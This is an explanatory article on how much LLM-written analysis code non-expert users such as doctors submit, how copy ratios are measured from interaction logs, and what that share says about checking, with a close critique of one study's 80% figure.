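# How much of the code that non-expert users submit is copied from an LLM, and what that shows about checking

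## Who the non-expert users are and why their analysis code is hard to check

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that produce text, including code, in reply to written requests. People with little or no programming training can now get working code from them by describing what they want. One common use is data analysis, where the code turns a table of records into a number, a figure or the result of a statistical test.

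A kidney doctor might have a spreadsheet of 300 transplant patients and want to know how long transplanted kidneys keep working, and whether patients with diabetes lose theirs sooner. This calls for survival analysis, a family of methods for studying the time until an event, which must account for patients who have not had the event when the study ends. The doctor describes the spreadsheet to an LLM and receives forty lines of Python, which the doctor can't read. The code runs on the first attempt. It draws two falling curves, which the doctor can read, and prints a hazard ratio of 1.4, meaning that patients with diabetes lose their transplanted kidneys at a rate 40% higher than the others.

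Some doctors now report in published papers that they use LLMs to write analysis code. Eynel, Oruc and colleagues (2026), in *Recipient Minus Donor Body Mass Index Difference and One-Year Graft Function*, studied 249 kidney recipients at a hospital in Diyarbakır, Türkiye. All five authors work in its nephrology department. They declare that ChatGPT generated Python code for their statistics, including survival curves, and that they reviewed the code, edited it as needed and verified the results. They add that coding errors remain possible. They do not say in the declaration how much of the generated code they kept or how they verified the results.

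For non-expert users in general, it is useful to know how much of the code they submit comes from an LLM and what that share shows about whether they checked it. The best-known figure for the share comes from Wang, Danek and colleagues (2024), who found in *Can Large Language Models Replace Data Scientists in Biomedical Research?* that about 80% of the code submitted by five medical researchers came from the LLM.

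### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert user is someone who needs code for another purpose and has little or no training in programming. *Non-Expert Programmers in the Generative AI Future* (Feldman and Anderson, 2024) defines non-expert programmers more narrowly, as people who lack substantial formal education in computer science, do not see programming as their main job, and program at work to get their main job done. Examples include consultants who compute statistics and restaurant managers who want to customize a booking system.

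Feldman and Anderson also sort people by what they can do with code. "Code writers" can write a program on their own. "Code adaptors" cannot write one from scratch, but they can understand and change code from elsewhere. "Code runners" have learned to run ready-made code and are stuck when it fails. The distinction matters for checking because an adaptor who gets the doctor's forty lines might notice that one of them selects the wrong patients, while a runner who suspects a fault can only throw the code away and ask again.

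Studies of non-expert users cover very different people. Feldman and Anderson's experiment used 67 undergraduates without programming experience. The experimenters judged the generated code themselves, so the results show how well such people describe a task but little about how well they check code. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, recruited marketing and sales staff with no professional experience in programming or data science. Of 26 such professionals, 18 said they used tools like ChatGPT to analyze data daily or weekly. Junus and Brophy (2026), in *Investigating Novice End-User Programmers’ Problem-Solving Through Student–GenAI Interaction Patterns*, studied first-year engineering students with slightly more programming experience, whom they call "novice end-user programmers". These students are learning to program to solve engineering problems,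 and most don't plan to become software developers.

Medical researchers and other scientists are harder to classify. Wang and colleagues describe their five participants as having "varying levels of coding expertise", which could include both adaptors and runners. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzed 527 written accounts from researchers and excluded anyone who never programs. An earlier interview and survey study, *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), drew on researchers at one well-resourced American university, who may have had more training than most scientists.

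Studies also define these groups differently. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 54 people in each of three groups: non-developers, novices and professionals. It counts anyone with academic experience of writing research code as a professional. A biologist who writes her own scripts would be a professional in that survey, while O'Brien and colleagues would treat her as a domain expert who programs for her science. Self-rating adds noise. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Data Analysis*, a randomized trial at a public health research institute, participants rated themselves in three programming languages, and one "advanced" rating was enough to classify someone as advanced overall. A percentage from one of these groups therefore can't be applied to another without some argument that the two are alike in the relevant way.

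People who program for their own work were copying code they only partly understood long before LLMs. Researchers call them end-user programmers. Under the usual definition, which *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (2026) takes from Ko and colleagues, they can have any level of skill, but they program to get a result for a goal in their own field. Ko, Abraham and colleagues (2011), in *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, already held that such people, and not professional developers, wrote most programs. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of 417 researchers at British universities, in which 56% wrote their own software and one in five of these had never been trained to do it. In *TweakIt*, Lau, Srinivasa Ragavan and colleagues (2021) describe data analysts, including chemists, molecular biologists and cognitive psychologists, who take snippets from colleagues or the web.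 The snippets often fail as they stand, so the analysts guess and tweak until something works. An LLM removes much of the tweaking because it can fit the code to the user's own file and column names from the start.

### Three ways of getting code from an AI

Fawzy and colleagues describe how AI coding tools moved from completion to chat to agents. All three are still in use, and "submitting" code means something different with each.

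With code completion, an AI model suggests the next words or lines as the user types in a code editor. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, made this familiar. The user accepts a suggestion or keeps typing, so the file ends up containing both the model's code and the user's. Submitting means handing in that mixed file or relying on what it produces.

In a chat interface, the user describes the task in ordinary language, the model replies with a block of code, and the user copies the code to wherever it will run. If an error message appears, the user can paste it back and ask for a fix. Outside a classroom, there is no formal submission. The doctor decides that the code is final and puts its output into a paper. A study can set a clear rule for submission. For example, Wang and colleagues had their participants work with LLMs on a purpose-built platform and submit a solution once it passed all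 of its test cases, which are automatic checks that compare a program's output with the expected result. The doctor's forty lines of code never go through such checks.

Agents write the code, run it, read the errors and revise, with little help from the user. Tools such as Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex made this way of working common in 2025. The user doesn't have to copy the code or even open the file, only accept the result. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, ran Anthropic's Claude in three modes on one set of eye-disease records. Chat mode could not run scripts by itself, Code mode wrote and ran them on the researchers' computer, and Cowork mode could also choose its own programming language and analytical strategy. In several Cowork runs the agent used Python where the original analysis had used R, and in one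 of them the switch distorted a result.

Virk and Liu's participants were in much the same position as an agent's user. The AI wrote and ran the code, and the participants saw only a plain-language explanation.

These differences limit what we can learn from any count of copied code. In chat, pasting is visible, and the user chooses to do it. An agent is designed to write nearly all the code, so a share close to 100% gives almost no information about the user.

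### Verification, over-reliance and vibe coding

Verification here means any step that could reveal that code does not do what its user needs, such as reading the code or running it on data with a known answer. The term is narrower in scientific computing. *Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018) explains that developers separate validation (does the model represent the real phenomenon?) from verification (does the computation work correctly?). We use one word for both because a doctor with a wrong hazard ratio has the same problem whichever of the two went wrong.

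The "could reveal" part of the definition excludes some steps that look like checks. For *Intrinsic capacity and risks of disability and mortality in octogenarians*, Osawa, Sasaki and colleagues used Claude to help write and debug R code for a type of survival analysis. They say that the first author reviewed the code line by line against the analysis plan, and that a co-author independently compared the reported estimates with the analysis output. The line-by-line review could expose a wrong formula. The comparison could catch a figure mistyped in the paper, but the estimates would still match the output if the code had analyzed the wrong patients.

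Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. If the doctor uses the forty lines without reading them and they happen to be correct, the doctor has not checked the code but has not over-relied on it either. A colleague who reads every line of a faulty script, misses the fault and accepts the script has checked it and still over-relied. A study therefore needs separate evidence of whether users checked the code and whether they accepted an error.

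Vibe coding is making software by prompting an AI and judging the result by running it, with little or no reading of the code. Fawzy and colleagues add that vibe coders deal with problems by prompting again instead of debugging systematically. For some software, running the program catches many problems. Someone who asks for a booking page knows what a working one looks like, and can click the button and see whether the booking appears. Most failures are visible on the screen, although this kind of check will not reveal a security hole.

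### Why a wrong analysis looks like a right one

Users have much less to check analysis code against. The doctor ran the code to find out a number, so has no known value to compare the result with. Software testers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is anything that lets a tester judge whether an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) gives the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, for which the right answers are easy to find. For most real programs, nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort.

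A toy example shows how a small coding error can go unnoticed. Suppose four patients have kidney transplants. One loses the kidney after one year and another after three. The other two leave the study with working kidneys, at two and four years. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, takes the fraction of kidneys still under observation that survive each loss, then multiplies these fractions together. At one year, three of four survive. At three years only two patients are left and one of them loses the kidney, so the estimated share of kidneys still working after three years is 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%. If the code misreads one column and treats the patients who left with working kidneys as losses, it computes 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 25%. Both versions run, draw a curve that starts at 100% and steps downward, and give a plausible result.

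This is a silent error, a mistake that lets the code run and give a plausible but wrong result. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), a study of AI-written scripts for construction safety, uses the similar term "silent failure" for scripts that run without an error message but get the safety rules wrong. Site staff without technical training would get no warning from such a script. Not every mistake in analysis code is silent. The tutorial *ChatGPT as a Tool for Biostatisticians* reproduces survival curves that an older ChatGPT model drew without starting them at 100%, a mistake that anyone who has seen a few survival curves would spot.

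Wu and colleagues found silent errors in a real analysis. When they gave Claude only the clinical aims and had it plan and run the study, all six runs in Chat and Code modes dropped the same 184 of 5,978 eyes because the code used a strict inequality (for example, "less than" where "less than or equal to" was right). The median time to reach good vision was 2.03 to 2.04 years across all the completed runs, so a user watching that figure would have seen nothing odd. In another run, the one distorted by the change of language, the code split the patients' follow-up into too many intervals. This error made the model look better by raising its concordance, a score for how well it ranks patients by risk, from 0.749 to 0.867.

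Knowing the subject gives some protection. The same run also reported that patients with better eyesight at the start kept good eyesight for a shorter time, and an accompanying text called the finding paradoxical without explaining it. An eye doctor might well have questioned it. But subject knowledge helps only when an error contradicts something the user already believes, and people mostly run analyses on questions whose answers they do not know. Wu and colleagues could identify the missing eyes because they had a published analysis of the same data, with its script, whereas the kidney doctor has no such analysis to compare against.

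This difficulty predates LLMs. Kanewala and Bieman reviewed 62 studies of scientific software, all from before 2013, and found that the lack of an oracle was among the main obstacles to testing it. Small faults could change a program's output without crashing it, and some had forced scientists to retract published work. In other cases, scientists thought they needed to change their physics model or develop new algorithms, and only later found that small faults in the code were the cause. Those scientists could at least ask someone who had written the program, which a non-expert with an LLM's code often cannot do.

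In many cases, there is also no written statement of what the code should do. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), a study of AI agents for spreadsheets, draws on earlier research in which end-user programmers tended to discover their requirements as they worked, and had trouble understanding AI output and spreadsheets they had not made. The kidney doctor may not have decided whether a patient who died with a working kidney counts as a loss. The forty lines of code will count that patient one way or the other, and a doctor who never considered the question has no reason to check which.

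## How the copied share is calculated from interaction logs

To find out how much of the forty lines the kidney doctor kept, a researcher needs the code the model wrote, the code the doctor finally used, and a rule for comparing them. Both versions come from an interaction log, a time-stamped record of a user's requests, the model's replies, and the user's edits, pastes, runs and submissions. Researchers differ in how much they log and which rule they apply. In the worked example below, the same edited script scores 73% under one rule and 88% under another.

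### What a log holds

Wang and colleagues could measure copying fairly easily because participants both prompted the LLM and ran the code on the study's own platform. They tracked requests to generate code and requests to improve or debug it, saved the code the LLM returned, and later compared it with what participants submitted.

Other researchers record interactions in finer detail. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, Rahe and Maalej (2025) gave 37 students in a first-semester course a ChatGPT-like chatbot for a Java exercise. They recorded every submission, along with the students' code changes, chatbot conversations, and copy and paste actions.

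*Cracking CodeWhisperer*, by Javahar, Budhrani and colleagues, studied computer science students who used Amazon's code completion tool. The researchers' editor plug-in logs eight kinds of event, including insertions, deletions, pastes, and leaving or returning to a file. It runs alongside CodeWhisperer but does not record which text CodeWhisperer produced, so the researchers infer this afterwards, mainly from text that appears several characters at a time. They list this inference as a threat to the study's validity. If a user leaves the editor, comes back and pastes something, they count the pasted text as coming from an external source, which could be ChatGPT, a programming forum or the user's own notes.

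The researcher then has to decide which model output to compare with each submission. This is simple when the user made one request and got one reply, but many users exchange several messages with the model. Rahe and Maalej compared each submission with every piece of code that the chatbot had produced earlier in the conversation. Wang and colleagues define their measure for one LLM-generated text and one submission, and do not specify which reply to use when there are several.

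### From code to tokens to a ratio

Wang and colleagues first parse both pieces of code into abstract syntax trees, which represent the structure of code according to the grammar of the programming language. For example, the line `num = len(df)` becomes an assignment with the name `num` on one side and a call of the function `len` on the table `df` on the other. These trees normally leave out spacing and comments, so tidying the layout or deleting the model's comments should not change the result.

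They then use the parsed code to split each text into tokens, the smallest meaningful pieces, such as names, numbers, operators and brackets. If each bracket counts as a token, `num = len(df)` has six: `num`, `=`, `len`, `(`, `df` and `)`.

Python's *difflib*, a standard module for comparing sequences, finds the overlap. It looks for the longest unbroken run of tokens that occurs in both texts. If several runs tie, it takes the one that starts earliest in the first text. It then repeats the search on the parts of both texts before that run, and on the parts after it, until it finds no more matches. The matching runs must therefore appear in the same order in both texts. If a user swaps two blocks of the model's code and changes nothing else, only one of them counts as a match.

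Adding up the lengths of the runs gives the number of matching tokens, and the copy ratio follows:

copy ratio = matching tokens / tokens in the submitted code

The denominator contains only the user's code. Anything that the model wrote and the user deleted has no effect on the ratio.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for a script that loads a table, counts the patients and compares two groups. The table has one row per tissue sample, and some patients gave more than one sample. The model writes `num = len(df)`, which counts rows. The user notices this and changes the line to `num = df["patient_id"].nunique()`, which counts unique patient IDs. One real cancer dataset in Wang and colleagues' benchmark has 10,945 samples from 10,336 patients, so the model's version would run normally but report 609 patients too many, or about 6%.

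Suppose the model's script has 60 tokens: 18 before the count line, 6 in it, 22 after it, and 14 at the end that draw a chart. The user doesn't want the chart and deletes the code for it. The corrected count line has 10 tokens, so the submission has 18 + 10 + 22 = 50 tokens.

The longest matching run that difflib finds has 23 tokens, the closing bracket of the count line and the 22 tokens after it. To the left of that run, it finds another of 20 tokens, the opening 18 plus `num =`. Between the two runs, the model's text has `len`, `(` and `df`, while the user's has `df`, `[`, `"patient_id"`, `]`, `.`, `nunique` and `(`. The opening bracket matches, but `df` doesn't count because it comes after the bracket in the model's text and before it in the user's. In total, 23 + 20 + 1 = 44 of the user's 50 tokens match, so the copy ratio is 44/50 = 0.88.

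The module also has its own similarity score, which treats the two texts symmetrically. It is twice the number of matches divided by the combined length, here 2 × 44/110 = 0.80. This score is lower because the combined length includes the deleted chart.

If the user deletes the chart but misses the error, all 46 tokens in the submission match, so the copy ratio rises to 1.00. If the user also renames `df` to `patients` to make the code easier to read, and the name occurs six times, 40 of the 46 tokens match, assuming everything else lines up.

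| What the user does, besides deleting the chart | Tokens submitted | Matching tokens | Copy ratio | Symmetric ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the patient count | 50 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Leaves the error in | 46 | 46 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Leaves the error in and renames `df` | 46 | 40 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Renaming a variable without checking anything lowers the ratio slightly more than finding and fixing the error. On Wang and colleagues' platform, a test case that compares `num` with the true number of patients would have stopped both faulty versions.

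Two features of difflib can also change the result. First, in texts of 200 or more items, difflib by default ignores any item whose repeats make up more than 1% of the text, unless it sits next to another match. This would often apply to brackets, commas and equals signs. In a longer script, the lone opening bracket in the example would no longer count. Wang and colleagues' reference solutions run to more than 20 lines and sometimes more than 50, so many scripts for these tasks could reach 200 items. The effect is probably small when there are few edits, and larger when they are scattered through the code. Second, the result can depend on which text comes first. Python's documentation gives the example of "tide" and "diet", which score 0.25 in one order and 0.50 in the other.

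### Other measures of similarity

Rahe and Maalej use Ratcliff/Obershelp similarity, a method from the 1980s that closely resembles difflib's. Before comparing, they cut both texts down to the function the exercise asks for, even out the spacing and remove line comments. This keeps code supplied with the exercise from inflating the score. They read submissions by hand and found that those scoring above 90% were unambiguously close to the generated code in structure and meaning, so they call these close matches. By the rule of thumb in difflib's documentation, anything over 0.6 is close. At the 90% threshold, none of the three submissions in the table is a close match by its symmetric ratio, not even the one where the user only deleted a chart.

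Jaccard similarity, which ignores order, is the number of distinct items two texts share divided by the number of distinct items in the two combined. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), a study of 10- to 17-year-olds learning Python with an early code-generating model, applies it line by line and averages over the lines of the final submission. The corrected count line shares five tokens with the model's version, including `df` this time, out of eleven distinct tokens in the two lines, so it scores 5/11, or 0.45. If the submission has five lines and the other four are unchanged, the average is 0.89. Every line has equal weight, so rewriting a long, complicated line lowers the average no more than rewriting a short one to the same degree. The study calls the result the "AI-Generated Code Ratio" and defines it as the percentage of code that the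 AI generated, but the calculation measures similarity, which is evidence of who wrote the code and not proof.

Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, use it to calculate two separate shares for code completions that developers accepted:

AI code remaining = 1 − (deletions + replacements) / length of the AI's code

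developer-added code = insertions / length of the final code

In the worked example, 44 of the model's 60 tokens survive, or 73%. The copy ratio of 88% uses the same overlap but divides it by the length of the user's script instead of the model's. The copied and added shares need not add up to 100%. If a developer replaces a line with a completely different one of the same length, the copied share falls but the added share does not change.

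To measure edit distance, researchers also have to find the AI's code again after the file around it has changed. Liang and colleagues' editor extension saves the file whenever the developer pauses for a second, and their software then searches the later versions for the original completion. In a sample of 125 pairs that they checked by hand, the software detected 94.7% of the edits. It drops versions that no longer resemble the original closely enough, unless the developer has deleted the completion entirely. Heavily rewritten code is therefore likely to be left out, which could make developers seem to edit less than they do.

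### Tracking where the code came from

A researcher can log how code is copied and pasted instead of comparing finished texts. Rahe and Maalej logged cut, copy and paste actions in both the chatbot window and the exercise window. They paired each copy with the paste that directly followed it and checked that the two texts were related. Such a pair is good evidence that code went from the chatbot into the answer, but it does not show how much of that code was still there at the end.

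Paste events and similarity scores can both miss a copying mistake like the one made by one of their students. The chatbot had produced a correct solution except for one unwanted word, `static`, in the first line of the function. After the student pasted in the error message, the chatbot returned a version without that word. The student copied only the new body, left the old first line in place, and repeatedly told the chatbot that the error was still there. The log would record a paste and the similarity would be very high, although the student had left out the only change that mattered.

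Zhang, Jhou and colleagues (2026), in *Editrail*, built a system that shows programming teachers where AI code entered a student's work. It combines a log of the student's keystrokes with logs of their exchanges with GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. It marks AI code as pasted, autocompleted, or typed by hand but very similar to AI output, and overlays the student's later edits. The researchers concede that students who know how the tracking works could get around it.

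Their summary figures are based on the number of edits, which gives very different results from measuring the amount of code. Direct pastes made up only 1.31% of the edits in their 40 recorded sessions, but a single paste can add a hundred lines that would take hundreds of edits to type. On one of the two tasks, one participant made 37 edits, while every participant's file had at least 198 lines, including the starter code.

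Code from coding agents can be tracked line by line. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from software developers who had installed a tool that records whether a person or an agent wrote each line of a commit (a saved version in a project's history). Agents wrote 55.3% of the committed lines. Of all the code that agents produced, 59.4% was committed, or 65.4% excluding code that the agent itself overwrote along the way. All three percentages describe the same group of developers, and any of them could be reported as the share of AI code that people keep.

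Hand labelling is the slowest method, and the only one here that looks directly at what a change means. Rahe and Maalej turned to it because their similarity score gives renaming a variable as much weight as replacing a method call. They read every change between consecutive submissions where the chatbot had generated code in between, and chose one of five labels:

- Copy All: the student submitted the generated code with no change in meaning.
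- Idea: the student took over an approach from the generated solution.
- Syntax: the student applied the form of a generic example.
- Explanation: the student followed a written explanation or instruction.
- None: the change had no visible connection to the chatbot's output.

The two researchers initially agreed on 82% of the labels. If we ignore the deleted chart, the worked example's faulty script with a renamed variable would be labeled Copy All, while the script with the corrected count would probably be labeled Idea. Their copy ratios are 0.87 and 0.88, respectively.

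Edit labels reflect what their designers thought was important. Liang and colleagues sorted edits with the help of an LLM, which agreed with human raters 94% of the time on a sample. Their scheme groups renamed variables and changed constants as "customizing", separate from changes to what the code does. This grouping is reasonable when the constant is the text of an on-screen message, but in analysis code, changing a cut-off from 365 days to 730 can change which patients the analysis includes and would still count as customizing.

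### Sources of bias

Two people who solve the same small problem will write some of the same code. Rahe and Maalej set a high threshold because, with so few possible solutions, even a heavily modified submission resembles what the chatbot produced. One person who tried Editrail similarly wanted to know whether a flagged passage was simply code that "could only be written in one way".

Wang and colleagues' benchmark gives a rough idea of how large this chance overlap can be. They used the same token comparison to measure how much of their own reference solutions, written by hand, also appeared in solutions by LLMs. The overlap was about 60% for easy tasks, and for hard tasks it was about 50% in R and 25% in Python, even though no user was copying from a model. Some of the overlap comes from the format of the tasks, because each question fixes the name of the output variable so that the test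 cases can find it. Wang and colleagues point out that the measure underestimates how similar two scripts are in what they do, since an LLM can do the same thing with different code. But it can overestimate copying, and a ratio of 0.6 on an easy task might mean very little. It would help to know the ratio for people who solved the same tasks without an LLM.

A second bias arises when users ask the model to improve code they wrote themselves. Suppose a user writes 40 tokens, asks for a fix, gets back a script with those 40 tokens and 10 new ones, and submits it. The copy ratio is 1.00, although the model contributed a fifth of the code. This bias always raises the ratio, and it could affect Wang and colleagues' figures because their platform offered this kind of request. A researcher can limit it by also comparing the submission with the user's previous version, as Rahe and Maalej do to see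 whether a student's new code is closer to the chatbot's output or to the student's earlier code.

The choice of reply can matter just as much. Instead of editing the line, the user who spots the wrong patient count might tell the model that some patients have several rows, then submit the corrected script without the chart. The copy ratio would be 0.88 measured against the first reply and 1.00 against the last. Taking the best match among all the replies also gives 1.00, but this method tends to raise the ratio for users who collect more replies, because there are more chances for one to resemble the submission. Using a single reply understates copying when people build a program from several. In the study of young Python learners, this happened in 12.9% of the tasks, where learners had the model write different parts separately.

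The measures differ in whether they count retyped code. A user who reads the model's answer and types it out leaves no paste event. Javahar and colleagues saw people do this in screen recordings and gave it a separate label. But their later figure for how much AI code users kept starts from inserted and pasted text, so it probably leaves out most retyped code. Similarity measures do count it, but they also count similar code that the user thought of independently. Editrail's category for typed code that resembles AI output has the same weakness, because the keystrokes can look identical in both cases.

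Some AI code never enters the log, such as when a user consults a second chatbot on a phone. Rahe and Maalej reduced this risk by running their experiment in person and forbidding outside help. Logging can also fail. Some of Javahar and colleagues' participants had no recorded interactions on a task, and the researchers could not tell whether these people had ignored the tool's suggestions or the plug-in had stopped working.

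Finally, an average depends on which submissions it includes. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* reports an average similarity of 63%, but only for tasks where learners used the code generator. They did not use it for 367 of 1,382 submitted tasks. Counting those as zero would lower the average to about 46%.

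## The study of five medical researchers

The 80% figure is an average of this kind. It comes from a small user study within a much larger project, in which Wang and colleagues mostly tested how well LLMs, working without a human user, could redo the data analysis in published cancer research. The figure dates from a preprint they posted in October 2024. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the article in January 2026 under a new title, *Making large language models reliable data science programming copilots for biomedical research*, that no longer mentions replacing data scientists.

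### Participants, platform and tasks

Wang and colleagues call the five participants "medical doctors" in the first version of the preprint and "medical professionals" in the second. In the first version's list of limitations, they write that the participants were "primarily" doctors, so one or two may not have been. They say only that the participants' coding skills varied, so it is unclear how many of the five could have written the code themselves.

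Each participant received three published cancer studies, with about ten coding tasks per study. In the third, *Convolutional neural network models for cancer type prediction based on gene expression*, Mostavi, Chiu and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to identify a tissue sample's cancer type, or classify it as normal, from its gene activity. Most participants finished the first two studies, but only a few attempted this one.

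The platform let participants plan an analysis by chatting with an LLM, with searches of Google and PubMed, a database of medical papers. They could ask the LLM to write new code in Python or R, or to repair or improve existing code. The platform then ran the code in a sandbox, closed off from the rest of the computer, and showed the output, error messages and figures. In a second window, participants could browse the tables and columns of the patient data. They did not have to install anything or move code from a chat window to another program, so changing the LLM's code took more effort than leaving it as it was.

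Each task was one step of a published analysis. It came with a description of the data tables, any code needed from earlier steps, and the exact name and format of the expected output. One task is to produce a table showing which patients have which types of mutation in which genes. Its tests check, among other things, that the table covers 130 patients and 95 genes and that the column for silent mutations adds up to 159. Tests for charts check that the code used the requested plotting tool and that the numbers behind the chart are right, but they don't check the chart's appearance. Participants submitted a solution once it passed all the tests.

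This removes much of the work that the kidney doctor would face, because someone else had already decided what to calculate, in which order, and what a finished answer should contain. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the patient data were "relatively clean, standardized, and semantically meaningful". Hospital spreadsheets often aren't, so an LLM's code may need more changes before it works on them.

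### The copy ratios by difficulty

Wang and colleagues report the copy ratio, the share of a submission's tokens that match the LLM's code, as a median for each study and level of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Medium | 0.44 | 0.75 | none given |
| Hard | 0.96 | 0.28 | none given |

A median of 0.88 means that in half of those submissions, at least 88% of the tokens matched. The Easy medians hardly differ between studies. The other medians range from 0.28 to 0.96 with no clear pattern. Hard tasks have the highest copied share in Study 1 and the lowest in Study 2. Wang and colleagues conclude that participants relied more on the LLM for easier tasks and that the results for complex tasks were more mixed. The Hard median in Study 1 does not fit the first conclusion well.

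Small samples could explain much of the variation. Five people with about 30 tasks each could submit at most about 150 solutions, and since few people tackled the third study, the total was probably closer to 100. Those submissions fall into seven groups, and Wang and colleagues report each group's median without its size. If a study had only one Hard task, its Hard median would be based on five submissions, or fewer if some people gave up.

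The researchers rated each task's difficulty by the number of operations in its reference solution. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, break each solution into separate operations. Python solutions with fewer than 10 operations counted as Easy, those with 10 to 15 as Medium, and longer ones as Hard. The cut-offs were lower for R, with fewer than 6 operations for Easy and 6 to 10 for Medium. Loading a software library counts as an operation. The prompt to GPT-4o includes an example with eleven operations, which would make it a Medium task, but four of them only load libraries.

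Mistakes can still be likely on an Easy task. Counting the patients in a table takes one or two lines of code, but the script in the earlier worked example counted tissue samples instead. The high share of copied code on Easy tasks therefore doesn't mean that participants copied only where mistakes were unlikely.

### Where 80% and 96% come from

Wang and colleagues report in the abstract that 80% of the submitted code came from the LLM, "with up to 96% reuse in some cases", but they do not explain how they calculated the 80%. The plain average of the seven medians is 72%, and the average of the three Easy medians is 86%. If we treat the medians as averages, which is only roughly right, about three-quarters of the submissions would have to be for Easy tasks to give 80%. The full benchmark is much harder, with only 30 Easy tasks among its 128 Python tasks, according to BioDSA, the project's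 website. The user study may have used an easier selection, participants may have finished more of the Easy tasks, or the researchers may have calculated the figure in some other way.

The result also depends on whether every submission or every token counts equally. Suppose a participant submits nine Easy solutions, each 20 tokens long with a copy ratio of 0.88, and one Hard solution of 200 tokens with a ratio of 0.28. The average over the ten submissions is 82%, but only about 214 of the 380 tokens match, or 56%. Someone who hears that "80% of the code" came from an LLM will probably think of the share of tokens. Wang and colleagues define the ratio for each submission, so they seem more likely to have averaged over submissions, which gives a short script that counts patients as much weight as a long survival analysis.

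The 96% equals the Hard median in Study 1. If it comes from there, it is not a maximum, despite the "up to". Half of the submissions in that group would have had a ratio of 0.96 or higher, and some may have matched the LLM's code completely.

The 80% figure is best read as a rough summary of results that were consistently high for short tasks but varied widely for longer ones. The medians are more useful for any particular purpose.

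### How much of the overlap would exist without copying

The overlap between the LLMs' solutions and the researchers' handwritten ones is a rough baseline, since no user copied code in either set. It was about 60% on Easy tasks. On Medium tasks it was about 60% in R and 40% in Python, and on Hard tasks it was about 50% in R and 25% in Python.

The participants' Easy medians are 24 to 28 percentage points above this baseline of overlap between people and LLMs who worked separately. That gap still suggests a lot of copying, but it's much smaller than the gap between 88% and zero. The Hard median of 0.96 in Study 1 is far above the baseline in either language.

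Two of the seven medians are not clearly above the baseline. The Hard median in Study 2 (0.28) is close to the Python baseline (0.25) and well below the R baseline. The Medium median in Study 1 (0.44) is just above the Python baseline (0.40) and below the R baseline. Participants could have got these results by writing the code themselves or by copying some parts and writing the rest in their own way, and the ratios don't show which they did. Knowing which language participants used in each study would narrow the possibilities, but Wang and colleagues do not report it.

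The baseline itself could be too low or too high. Its LLM solutions include many that failed the tests, whereas every submission in the user study passed. Two correct solutions may well resemble each other more than a correct one resembles a faulty one, which would make the baseline too low. But the researchers who wrote the reference solutions know how to program. Doctors working alone might write less conventional code that looks less like an LLM's, which would make the baseline too high.

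Evidence from other kinds of programming shows that a baseline of 60% is not a general property of code. *code_transformed* (2025) compared human and LLM solutions to the same programming contest problems. When the LLMs saw only the problem, their code was relatively dissimilar to the human code. That paper used different measures, so its numbers are not directly comparable, but more overlap makes sense in short analysis tasks, where the column names are fixed and there is often one customary command for the job.

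*Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code* (2024) describes a similar problem with short functions. It rejects similarity to human-written code as a sign that an LLM memorized that code during training, because a high score would be just as consistent with a simple problem that has one obvious answer.

*code_transformed* also supports the concern that repair requests inflate the copy ratio, because the LLMs' code most resembled the human solution when the LLMs had seen that solution first. Wang and colleagues tracked how often participants asked for improvements, but they do not report separate copy ratios for code first written by the participant and code first written by the LLM.

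### The survey and the claim about productivity

After the tasks, participants filled in a ten-item questionnaire and could add comments. Wang and colleagues adapted the questionnaire from the Health-ITUES, a scale for rating health technology that its developers first tested with nurses who used a scheduling tool. According to *Health Information Technology Usability Evaluation Scale (Health-ITUES) for Usability Assessment*, answers run from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and a higher score means that users find the technology more usable.

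The platform's average ratings were 4.0 for system usability, 3.5 for system complexity, 3.4 for output quality and 3.0 for support and integration. Wang and colleagues interpret these as a positive experience overall. The ratings seem more lukewarm than that, since 3.0 is the midpoint of the scale and output quality scored only 3.4. With only five participants, one person answering a point higher throughout a category would raise its average by 0.2. It is also unclear whether 3.5 for complexity means that participants found the platform fairly simple or fairly complicated.

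The comments were favorable. One participant wanted to keep using AI for research with their own data, and another valued the platform for helping them learn programming and data analysis. None of the four categories covers how participants checked the code or how confident they were in it.

Wang and colleagues treat the high copied share as a sign of productivity. They write that participants "heavily relied" on the LLM's code and take this as validation that LLMs streamline data science. They report that the LLM typically supplied a first solution, and the participant worked with the LLM to remove errors and then refined the result. This is a reasonable way to work, and the code people kept was presumably of some use to them. The participants' main job is medicine, so producing passing code for dozens of steps from real cancer research is also impressive.

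Showing a productivity gain requires a comparison of either time or how much people get done, and the user-study results include neither completion times nor a group without the LLM. A participant who asked for fifteen repairs over an afternoon and submitted the last reply unchanged would have a copy ratio of 1.00 measured against that reply, the same as someone who finished in a minute. The participants may well have saved a great deal of time, but the copied share doesn't measure this. Wang and colleagues say that future studies need to confirm the wider benefits, such as faster drug development.

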